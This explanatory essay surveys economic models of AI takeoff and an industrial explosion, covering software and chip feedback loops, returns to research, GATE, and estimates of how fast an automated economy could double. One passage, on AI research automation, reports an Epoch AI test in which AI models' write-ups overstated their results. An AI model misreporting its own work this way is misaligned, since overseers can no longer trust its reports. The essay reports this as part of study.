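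Chip improvements also take longer to have their full effect. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model described below, distinguishes software gains, which apply to every chip already installed, from hardware gains, which apply only to new ones. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but the old chips stay in the data centers. If the stock of compute is growing 2.5x a year and next year's chips turn out twice as fast as planned, the stock grows 4x that year. It would grow 5x if the chips already installed also doubled in speed.

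The high odds for chip production follow from the equation for K. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so production grows exponentially at a steady rate even without better technology, and even a slight improvement in robot technology makes the growth rate rise. Scarce minerals could slow growth if each ton takes more work to extract. Davidson and colleagues reply that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

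Even if acceleration is likely, it may come late or start from a low speed. In one scenario they find fairly plausible, AI progress begins at roughly its 2020–2024 pace even with all three loops running, because fabs take so long to build. It then speeds up until doubling takes months or less. They also consider a theoretical limit at which effective compute doubles about once a day. This figure includes software, so it doesn't mean the world's chips would double daily. They estimate that energy captured on Earth would allow chip production to grow about 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings.

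### Returns to research

For the software and chip technology loops, acceleration depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. The equation in *GATE* has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms, with research effort I in place of compute for experiments:

S′ ÷ S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ.

S is the efficiency of the technology and θ is a constant. A larger φ means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means extra effort helps more. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−φ). The ratio r = λ ÷ φ is called the returns to research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

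*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double software efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. Each later doubling needs three times as many papers as the last in the first case below, and 1.5 times as many in the second.

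| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, first case | Time | Papers needed, second case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, progress fizzles out because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers. In the second, the number of researchers grows faster, and the equation's solution reaches infinity after eight months.

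Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings produce a 32-fold improvement in about ten months, so progress can be fast in the first year even if it later fizzles out. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both cases would be less extreme in practice, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

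To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a technology has improved with how fast the cumulative effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition that gives a central value of 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. The central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After adjusting for kinds of progress these figures miss, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. This upward adjustment is largely judgment. Research effort is also hard to measure, and the analysis used the number of people publishing in the field as a proxy.

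The estimates for hardware are much higher. Computation per dollar for graphics chips has doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending since 2006, and about seven times over a longer period. Eth and Davidson note that these values are probably too high, because factory experience and economies of scale also made chips cheaper. Much of the spending also went on experiments, which AI researchers can't replace by thinking more. But the values would have to be several times too high for r to fall below 1, so slow experiments or slow factories seem more likely than a shortage of ideas to stop the chip technology loop.

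The software loop has a similar weakness, because a fixed stock of chips also limits experiments. This is why Whitfill and colleagues' model has no software takeoff. Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could reduce the compute that experiments need and so overcome this limit.

### Davidson's takeoff model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) puts the software and chip technology loops into a model of the whole economy. The report estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. At each step, the model multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the tasks AI can do. AI workers then add to research and economic output, which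 raises all three factors for the next step.

Davidson's best guess was that AI would need 10³⁶ FLOP of training, using 2020 algorithms, to do every cognitive task, and a ten-thousandth of that to do 20% of them. He estimated returns to research at about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. With these values, going from 20% of tasks to all of them takes about 12 years if AI doesn't contribute to its own development, and about five if it does. In 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, the median transition took three years, and 80% took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

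The simulations also show doubling times shrinking as full automation approaches. The table converts Davidson's shorter medians from years into months.

| Time before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Computation per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 37 months | 35 months | 21 years |
| 5 years | 32 months | 29 months | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 14 months | 14 months | 2.4 years |
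| 1 year | 4 months | 2 months | 8 months |

Most of the change comes in the last two years. Human research budgets can't produce such a sudden change, because progress depends on *cumulative* research. In Davidson's example, growth in yearly spending on hardware research jumps from 5% to 17%, but cumulative spending still takes about eight years to start growing even 10% a year. When AI can do most of the work, however, millions of researchers become available almost at once, and cumulative research can double within months.

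None of these columns shows the installed stock of compute. If computation per dollar doubled every four months and spending stayed constant, the compute added each month would also double every four months, and the stock would reach that doubling time later. Davidson's model includes a delay between a research result and the chips that use it, but no delay in putting AI to work. Davidson warns that omitting this second delay probably makes world output grow too fast in the model.

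The model has no robots in its research sector. A fixed share of tasks needs equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. With unlimited AI workers and no additional equipment, hardware research would speed up about 100-fold, but world output would rise only about sixfold, or about fourfold according to the longer *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson calls these limits a wild guess. The four-month doubling time depends on the 100-fold limit. If a shortage of laboratories and test wafers limited chip research to a sixfold speed-up, computation per dollar would improve far more slowly.

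Some of the model's inputs have since proved too cautious. Davidson expected worldwide spending on AI chips to double about every three years, even after investors recognized AI's potential, and the early part of the model has performance per dollar doubling at roughly the same rate. Recently, the largest cloud companies' capital spending has been doubling about every 16 months and performance per dollar about every 21 months. Much of this speed-up came from higher spending and from shifting existing wafers to AI, so it isn't evidence that the feedback loops have started.

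### How far AI research had been automated by autumn 2026

The software loop had begun to operate by then, though people still directed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Anthropic's model Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

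AI models were further behind at inventing new methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

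In Davidson's model, if AI takes over a share x of the tasks and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). With unlimited AI workers, it rises by at most the cube of that factor, using Davidson's best guess for how much the remaining tasks limit output. If Anthropic's 26% counted as full automation, research effort would be between 1.35 and 2.5 times what people could supply alone. That gain is useful but far less than the thousandfold increase in researchers that would make doubling times collapse. It would be smaller if the remaining tasks, such as inventing new methods, matter most.

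### GATE and the cost of growing quickly

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) builds partly on Davidson's work. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on chips and software to make people as well off as possible over time. More compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute. In its default settings, full automation requires about 10^36.5 FLOP of effective training compute.

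Unlike Davidson's table, GATE follows the stock of physical compute, Q:

Q′ = I × H − 0.3 × Q.

I is the basic price of the chips bought each year, H is the computation per year that a dollar buys, and 30% of the stock wears out each year. Epoch AI follows Davidson in setting the returns to hardware research at 5.2, so chip technology improves hyperbolically at first. The gains then shrink as H approaches a physical limit about 100,000 times its current level.

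GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive. With the default settings, the planner pays

((1 + 2u)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8u

times the basic price, where u is the yearly rate of additions divided by the stock. When the stock doubles every nine months, this works out at about 14 times the basic price. It rises to about 106 times for a doubling time of three months and 1,600 times for one month. With the same chip technology, a unit of compute would therefore cost over 100 times as much at the monthly pace as at today's.

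The 2 in the formula is the time in years that the industry needs to expand without extreme costs. Epoch AI based it on 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. If robots could cut this time to two months, doubling every month would cost about six times the basic price, which is less than doubling every nine months costs with human builders. GATE keeps the time constant, so it can't show this effect. In practice the time would fall only if every slow supplier sped up, including the makers of lithography machines.

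The main published results concern economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output may grow more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and more than 30% a year once it has automated 50–70%. They then assumed three obstacles: developers could capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubted that full automation was possible, and displaced workers couldn't change jobs. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

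Potlogea and Ho don't treat these numbers as forecasts. The default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, more than 30 times what the four largest cloud companies expect to spend on all capital projects in 2026. Investors face risks and limits that the planner doesn't, so the model is more useful for understanding how the feedback works than for predicting when it will happen.

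GATE's treatment of physical work is a more serious problem here. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of *GATE* (2025) that the model lets AI without a body replace human labor in every task, although many tasks would need robots. The modeled economy can therefore automate physical work without building robots, but its chip factories still take as long to build as they did with human crews. The first assumption makes economic growth too fast, and the second may make compute growth too slow if robots arrive.

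### The slowest task sets the pace

The main economic objection to these models is that the tasks AI can't do would limit the speedup. If designing a fab takes an hour but pouring its concrete takes as long as before, the fab still opens at about the same time. Economists measure how strict this limit is with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is zero, production needs each kind of work in fixed proportions, so extra designers can't replace missing builders at all. If σ is 1 or above, enough extra design work can always make up for a shortage of builders.

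GATE's default for σ is about 0.61 and Davidson's is about 0.67. For values below 1, output has a ceiling as long as some tasks need people. If unlimited AI does a share x of the tasks and workers move freely to the others, the work done can rise by at most

(1 ÷ (1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ)).

Davidson's cube is the case where σ is two-thirds. The table gives the ceiling for other values, assuming equipment and materials are not limiting.

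| Elasticity of substitution | 50% of tasks automated | 80% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2x | 5x | 10x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 25x | 100x |
| 0.61 (GATE) | 6x | 59x | 345x |
| 0.67 (Davidson) | 8x | 125x | 1,000x |

The evidence for the two models' values is weak, and those values describe the whole economy. A chip supply chain is probably closer to the top row, at least over a few years, because no improvement in circuit design can replace a missing EUV machine or packaging line. In that row, automating 90% of the work allows only about three doublings, which an economy that doubled its output every month would complete in about three months.

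Physical tasks may be the last to be automated. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, often require more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) applies this observation to a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any job given enough compute and labor's share of income eventually falls to zero. Bara separates cognitive from physical work and assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. In a numerical example, AI can take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

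These dates depend on compute growing about 22% a year, far below both Dean's projection and the measured 2.5x. At 2.5x, the 92 years shrink to about 20. The starting point is also too low. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI compute as 10²² operations per *second*, but the example starts from 10²² per *year*, about 30 million times less. With both corrections, compute would be sufficient for the physical work in just over a year.

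Correcting the number of workers moves the date the other way, because the example has only about half a million full-time workers. With a workforce of 3.5 billion, the corrected date is about 11 years away. The date changes so much with these inputs that the example can't be used to predict when physical work will be automated. The example also counts only the computation that a robot needs, not the robot itself.

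The argument that still holds concerns tasks that machines can't do at any price. Bara shows that if humans must still do one essential kind of physical work, workers keep a constant share of income. But Bara's formula sets σ at 1, which means more cognitive work can always compensate for limited physical work, so output keeps growing with compute, though more slowly. Growth would stop at a ceiling only if σ were below 1 and humans still had to do an essential task.

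Forecasters who expect an industrial explosion accept much of this reasoning but reply that capable robots would remove the bottleneck. Once robots can pour the concrete, install the machines and repair each other, they argue, physical labor grows as fast as the factories that make it, and the ceiling in the table disappears. This works only if robots do nearly all the tasks. With σ close to zero, going from 90% to 99% of tasks raises the ceiling from 10x to 100x, so automating the last awkward jobs in a fab or a mine can raise it by the same factor as automating all the easier ones.

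Full automation would bring the economy back to K′ = aK, with a new limit on the growth rate a. Labor would no longer hold back production, but robots would still need ore, energy and equipment, and a wafer would still spend months in the fab unless someone found a faster process. How quickly the economy could double would depend on how long its machines take to produce copies of themselves and everything those copies need.

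## How do forecasters get from robots to doubling in months or weeks?

Forecasters first estimate how long an automated industry would take to copy itself with today's technology, usually about a year. They then assume that robots and factories get cheaper to make with every doubling, so the doubling time shrinks to months and then weeks. These doubling times are for robots or industrial output, not compute.

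*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. Robot factories then take over and copy themselves about once a year. The final stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things on the scale of atoms, which might double in days or weeks. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for the physical economy doubling weekly.

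### AI-directed workers

In the first stage, robots are still scarce, so people do the physical work with guidance from AI. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise each of them in real time and coordinate whole sites. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. They estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, based on studies of mostly manual jobs in which someone three standard deviations above the average produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. They estimate that better management would make firms about three times as productive, based on a gain of two standard deviations in firm productivity, which is a factor of 1.7 to 3.7. Office workers moving into manual jobs would add another factor of two. The product is 12, which they round to about ten.

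Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates a much smaller gain from similar data in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026). In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the variation between plants comes from things AI could fix, such as management and worker education, and fixing them would raise output by around 15%. The threefold gain from management therefore looks too high, and faster workers don't help where a furnace limits the speed of production. Some commenters on Davidson and Hadshar's essay think the tenfold estimate is too low, because the best workers may be many times better than average and poor countries have more catching up to do. The figure matters little for later doubling times, because the gain happens only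 once.

### Factories that build factories

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long physical capital takes to produce its own value in new capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the essay misprints both figures as billions). At that rate, this takes 2.1 years. The figure leaves out the cost of labor and the extra cost of building factories quickly, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to offset both. They also expect AI management to cut the time by a factor of two to four, which gives a doubling time of a year or less.

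In the equation K′ = aK, these figures give a = 0.48 per year. New capital starts producing before the first two years are over, so the stock would double in ln 2 ÷ 0.48, or 1.4 years. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, a falls to 0.38 and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. Two years is therefore a fair starting point, and shortening it to one year depends on a judgment about AI management.

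Two other assumptions make the estimate too fast. It counts only the manufacturers' own capital, although power plants need far more capital for each dollar of output than most factories do. It also assumes that industry reinvests everything it makes. The authors acknowledged in a reply to a commenter that people now reinvest only about 20% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long at that rate.

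### Why a robot pays for itself sooner than it can replicate

Davidson and Hadshar's second method, to which they give less weight, starts from the price of a robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with good AI, twice as productively, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly estimated that a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in about six months, which implies work worth about $200,000 a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock. Its work would be worth about $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

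None of these figures is a doubling time, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the factory lasts ten years, each year's robots cover a tenth of its cost. But if the robot population doubles every year, the industry needs as much new factory space each year as it already has, so the factory cost per robot is about ten times as high. The same applies to the mines, steel mills and power plants that supply the factory.

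The payback calculation also values a robot's work at human wages. Once robots are plentiful, their work will sell for much less, and growth will depend on how much new equipment the robots can produce. The first few robots could still be extremely profitable, which would attract investment.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust for the cost of factories. To double in five months, the industry would have to build factories in weeks instead of one to two years. If it doubles every two years, factory costs are only five times as high, and the robots have about five times as long to earn the money. This raises the estimate to between one and two years. They then roughly halve it, because about half of a robot's present cost may be human office work that AI would do almost for free.

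In the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026), the economy's doubling time depends only loosely on a robot's payback time. If robot bodies and the compute to run them cost ten times as much, the payback time rises from six weeks to over a year, but the economy still doubles in just over two years at present working hours. Most of the capital that has to double is in factories, machinery and power plants, so even free robots would speed up growth only slightly.

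### Binder's estimate from industrial accounts

Binder's own estimate uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US government's tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries, and related tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. If industry reinvests all its output,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is the materials and services that production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and Bx is the capital that the industries need. The last term is therefore the new capital an economy needs to grow at rate g. Binder solves for the mix of industries that gives the highest g, called the Von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician who first studied the problem.

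US totals give a rough check on the growth rate, g. Binder counts $27 trillion of private equipment and structures, or about $34 trillion with roads, water systems and public utilities. Equipment loses 10–20% of its value each year and structures lose 2–4%, so capital loses about 9% overall if each makes up half. US GDP in 2017 was about $19.5 trillion, or 57 cents per dollar of capital. Subtracting depreciation gives g = 0.48 a year, a doubling time of 17 months. With free labor, the detailed tables give 0.61, or 14 months. The detailed figure is higher because the fastest-growing economy makes few consumer goods and concentrates on machinery, metals and construction.

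Binder then adds longer working hours, poorer ores, construction delays, and the cost of robots and compute. The longer "emergency" hours are those that factories say they could keep up in a national emergency. A $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers. An eight-chip H100 server, which costs $425,000 with its share of the data center, replaces about 130.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
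|---|---|---|
| Emergency hours, with the cost of robots and compute | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, but plants run 168 hours a week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency hours, delays and some consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |
| 168 hours a week, delays and some consumption | 0.57 | 15 months |

The delays are one month for equipment and six months for structures. In the August 2026 article, Binder sums up the results as a doubling time of roughly a year, or 20 months if people consume half the output. Data from other rich countries give similar rates.

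This estimate is stronger than Davidson and Hadshar's because it follows the whole supply chain and doesn't assume better management. But chipmaking is a weak point. The capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so chip fabs are assigned the same capital per dollar of output as the average electronics factory. When a commenter suggested chips would be the main bottleneck, Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital and that producing more can compensate for long lead times, but had not yet studied this in detail.

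In Binder's fastest-growing economy, every industry grows at the same rate, so chips also double about once a year. That is slower than AI compute's current doubling time of nine months, but faster than the one and a half to two years that forecasts without robots imply for the early 2030s. A fully automated economy would therefore roughly restore the recent pace. Compute could double faster than the rest of the economy only while compute's share of output was rising.

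The robots would also need compute. If one server can do the work of 130 people, each of its H100s does the work of about 16, so replacing 3.5 billion workers would take about 215 million H100s. If the amount of compute added each year keeps growing 2.5x annually, the world's stock will pass that level in 2028. The 215 million figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for which plausible values span four orders of magnitude.

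### The first doubling takes longer

An automated industry would start from almost nothing, so it couldn't double the whole economy in its first year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (Binder, 2026) models an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share s of the existing economy's output Y each year:

K′ = gK + sY.

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output needs v dollars of capital, that takes

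t = ln(1 + gv ÷ s) ÷ g.

The totals above give g = 0.59 and v = 1.74. With these values, the first doubling takes about 4.1 years if the automated sector receives 10% of existing output and 3.1 years if it receives 20%. In Binder's more detailed model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. If AI could run capable robots from 2030, the yearly doublings would therefore begin around 2033 or 2034.

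### Months without new technology

American factories in 2017 used methods suited to expensive workers and low interest rates. Binder calculates how much faster an automated economy could grow if it used methods suited to cheap robots. It could do without offices, canteens and payroll departments, and build lighter machines that wear out sooner, since industry would soon grow so large that a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for most of that time. It could also return to older methods that used more labor and less machinery. For some goods, Binder's model uses the cheapest method from tables going back to 1947.

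Together these changes raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which gives a doubling time of four to eight months. If half of output went to consumption, the doubling time would be about eight to 16 months. Binder is most confident about removing the costs of human staff and less confident about the other changes.

One commenter on the series estimated a doubling time as short as five weeks by assuming every machine is scaled down to a fifth of its normal length. Many processes speed up in proportion as they shrink, but some, such as heating in ovens, don't. Each product would also have only 1/125 of the usual mass, and the small machines would have to build full-sized ones before they could supply the ordinary economy.

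### How Wright's law turns a year into weeks

Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If robots and their factories cost half as much to make, the same industry can make twice as many in a year, so the doubling time halves. If costs halve every n doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. This is the hyperbolic equation from the previous section, with ε = 1 ÷ n.

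Davidson and Hadshar collect values of n for other industries and the whole economy: 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy, and 3 for the economy. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, gives 0.2, which they treat as an outlier. They expect n to be between 1 and 5 for robots. With n = 3, each doubling takes about 20% less time than the last.

The table starts with a doubling time of 12 months and shortens each doubling by 20%.

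| Doublings completed | Capacity | Time elapsed | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 0 | 12 months |
| 3 | 8x | 29 months | 6.1 months |
| 6 | 64x | 44 months | 3.1 months |
| 11 | 2,048x | 55 months | 1 month |
| 18 | 262,144x | 59 months | 6.6 days |

The first three doublings take almost two and a half years, and the last seven take four months. The total time can never exceed 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months.

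Small changes in the rate of learning make a large difference to how much industry must grow first.

| Each doubling shorter by | Doublings to halve costs | Growth before monthly doubling | Time | Growth before weekly doubling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16x | 1.9 years | 64x | 2.0 years |
| 30% | 1.9 | 128x | 3.1 years | 4,096x | 3.3 years |
| 20% | 3.1 | 2,048x | 4.6 years | 262,000x | 4.9 years |
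| 13% | 5 | 262,000x | 7.1 years | 540 million x | 7.6 years |
| 7% | 9.6 | 17 billion x | 13 years | 4 × 10¹⁶ x | 14 years |

The first and fourth rows roughly mark the ends of Davidson and Hadshar's range. From the first to the fourth, the time to reach weekly doubling rises less than fourfold, but the growth required rises from 64-fold to 540-million-fold. Starting with a doubling time of 24 months instead of 12 doubles all the times and adds about three doublings at the 20% rate. Whether weekly doubling happens therefore depends mainly on how far industry can grow.

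### Do learning rates carry over to self-copying factories?

Davidson and Hadshar took their historical learning rates for the whole economy, agriculture and Moore's law from a study of cumulative research spending. Applying those rates to the number of robots assumes that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. The only figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, without the underlying data.

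A more serious problem is that historical costs include wages. Many products became cheaper because companies replaced workers with machines, a saving that a fully automated industry can't repeat. Binder calculated the Von Neumann growth rate for American industry at several dates since 1947, assuming free labor each time. The rate fell by more than half over seven decades, even as production grew and most goods became cheaper to make. Companies were saving labor by using more capital per unit of output, which makes an industry slower to copy itself. A robot economy would have the opposite incentive, so the decline needn't continue. But the record gives no direct evidence that experience shortens the time industry takes to replicate itself.

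Learning also has to continue far beyond the range of most data. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate over nine orders of magnitude of growth in robot numbers. The final doubling time is a few days if costs fall tenfold for every five orders of magnitude, a few hours if they fall tenfold for every three, and less than a second if they fall as fast as production grows. Learning must level off before that last point, because no factory could copy itself in under a second.

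In the comments, a reader argued that superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot than people do, which would make the whole learning curve steeper. The authors replied that AI might learn ten times as much per robot, but that the gain would happen only once. An industry that would otherwise reach monthly doubling at 100 billion robots would reach it at 10 billion and then follow the same curve. They conceded that learning curves probably flatten near the limits of a given technology, and that a smarter researcher might be able to move on to a new technology when people could not. That would extend the curve, but nobody knows how far.

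### Delays count for more as growth speeds up

Cheaper machines don't help much if they take a long time to come into use. Suppose each machine starts producing a time τ after its builders commit the materials, and industry doubles every T. Industry grows by a factor of 2^(τ/T) during the delay, so to sustain that pace, machines must be that many times as productive as they would have to be without the delay.

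With a delay of six months, the factor is 1.4 for yearly doubling, 64 for monthly doubling, and 67 million for weekly doubling. The worked example therefore requires delays to shrink almost as fast as costs, which Wright's law by itself doesn't guarantee.

Binder derives the same result for an economy with a single industry. If machines reproduce their own value twice a year and the delay is six months, the doubling time is 7.3 months, compared with 4.2 months without the delay. Making the machines ten times as productive shortens it only to 2.4 months with the delay, but to less than two weeks without it.

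This formula also settles part of a dispute about mines. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay pointed out that a new mine takes over a decade of exploration and study, then 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. Davidson and Hadshar replied that a three-year lead time doesn't prevent yearly doubling, because the industry can start eight (2³) times as many mines every three years, and mines account for little of the total cost. This works for yearly doubling, but monthly doubling would require starting 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, times as many mines every three years, so mines would have to open within weeks.

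### Fruit flies, rats and duckweed

The forecast for the final stage rests partly on biology. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar consider them too simple to rebuild an economy, so they look at animals with brains, which can act on what they sense. In ideal conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar first called days or weeks an upper bound on how fast robots could double, but withdrew the term after a commenter objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. They now think the biological figure could be too slow or too fast. It could be too fast because flies may be unable to do the work the comparison requires.

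Flies and rats also have an advantage over factories because they eat food that plants have already made. One commenter estimated that growing an animal takes around 1 megajoule per kilogram, while making industrial equipment from ore takes about 100. Industrial equipment handles roughly 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. Dividing 100 megajoules by that power gives a replication time of four months to three years, close to the estimates from economic data.

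Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better comparison because it makes its own food from sunlight. A study that the commenter cited found doubling times of 1.3 to 4.5 days. But duckweed's raw materials are unusually easy to get. It takes carbon dioxide from the air and dissolved minerals from the water, so it doesn't need to crush rock or smelt metal, and it only has to make more duckweed. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), Binder notes that fast-growing algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances.

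Living things show that physics allows a solar-powered system to copy itself in days, but a system able to make steel, motors and chips may not be able to copy itself that fast. One commenter proposed that engineered organisms could combine into larger working bodies. Davidson and Hadshar doubted this because they saw no example in nature of millions of fly-sized animals merging into a large one, and because larger and more sophisticated animals generally reproduce more slowly.

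### How quickly could an energy supply copy itself?

If a solar panel takes a time E to generate the energy used to make it, a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than 1 ÷ E, so its doubling time can't be shorter than E × ln 2. Commenters on Davidson and Hadshar's essay pointed out that current panels take one to four years to generate that energy. Binder puts the figure for large installations at about a year, which would make the minimum doubling time about eight months.

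In Binder's model, an otherwise streamlined economy doubles every 17 months if it runs entirely on present solar technology, compared with every seven months on today's mix of fuels. Abandoning fossil fuels therefore slows the early doublings, but the Wright's-law example depends on those doublings getting faster.

It seems physically possible for solar power to grow much faster. A conventional panel is heavy because it has to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designed a plastic film, less than a tenth of a millimeter thick, that would last one year. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Counting the factories that make the parts and the delays along the way, its shortest possible doubling time is 16 days. Across four designs, with up to 12 days of transport at each step, the shortest doubling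 time ranges from about ten days to a month.

The film relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and tests of one battery ingredient have lasted only hundreds of hours. The result is also a limit for energy alone. In Binder's model of the present economy, making energy free cuts the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder thinks bulk materials are unlikely to prevent doubling in weeks, but vehicles, robots and chips might because they need longer supply chains.

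### How much room is there to grow?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many robots the Earth could support, to see whether growth could continue long enough to reach weekly doubling. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the planet. If robots used 5% of it and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 10¹⁴ of them. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the number could grow a billionfold, or 30 doublings, which is more than enough in the first four rows of the sensitivity table.

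But robots are the newest and smallest part of the system. The calculation assumes that factories, mines and power plants, which already exist on a huge scale, get cheaper at the same pace. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a type of capital that improves more slowly could hold back the rest. Energy use is a better measure of how far industry as a whole can grow. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and Binder estimates that solar panels on all of the Earth's land could supply about 6,000 terawatts. The table applies the 20% learning rate and assumes that industry needs as much energy per unit of output as it does now.

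| Energy supply | Multiple of present use | Doublings | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a sixth of all land | 56x | 5.8 | 3.3 months |
| Solar panels on all land | 333x | 8.4 | 1.9 months |
| 5% of all sunlight reaching the Earth | 556x | 9.1 | 1.6 months |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 11,000x | 13.4 | 18 days |

At this learning rate, industry runs out of energy on Earth before it reaches weekly doubling. Eighteen doublings from today would require about 24 times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. If machines used a tenth as much energy, three more doublings would be possible. With solar panels on all land, that would be enough to reach monthly doubling but not weekly doubling. Reaching weekly doubling on that land without more efficient machines would require costs to halve about every one and a half doublings, which is near the fast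 end of Davidson and Hadshar's range.

Nuclear fusion could supply more energy than sunlight on land, but its heat would warm the planet. The Earth absorbs about 70% of incoming sunlight. Adding a tenth to that heat would raise the planet's temperature by roughly 6°C before any feedbacks, because the heat the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Energy use would reach that level after growing 780-fold, or between nine and ten doublings. Solar panels add much less heat, since they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway.

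Some materials run short sooner. Binder estimates that building four times the present capital stock would largely exhaust the world's oil. An economy ten times larger would need to mine ores containing about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are bound within ordinary rock, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and iron and aluminum ores are plentiful. These shortages would force industry to change its methods within the first two or three doublings, but they needn't stop its growth.

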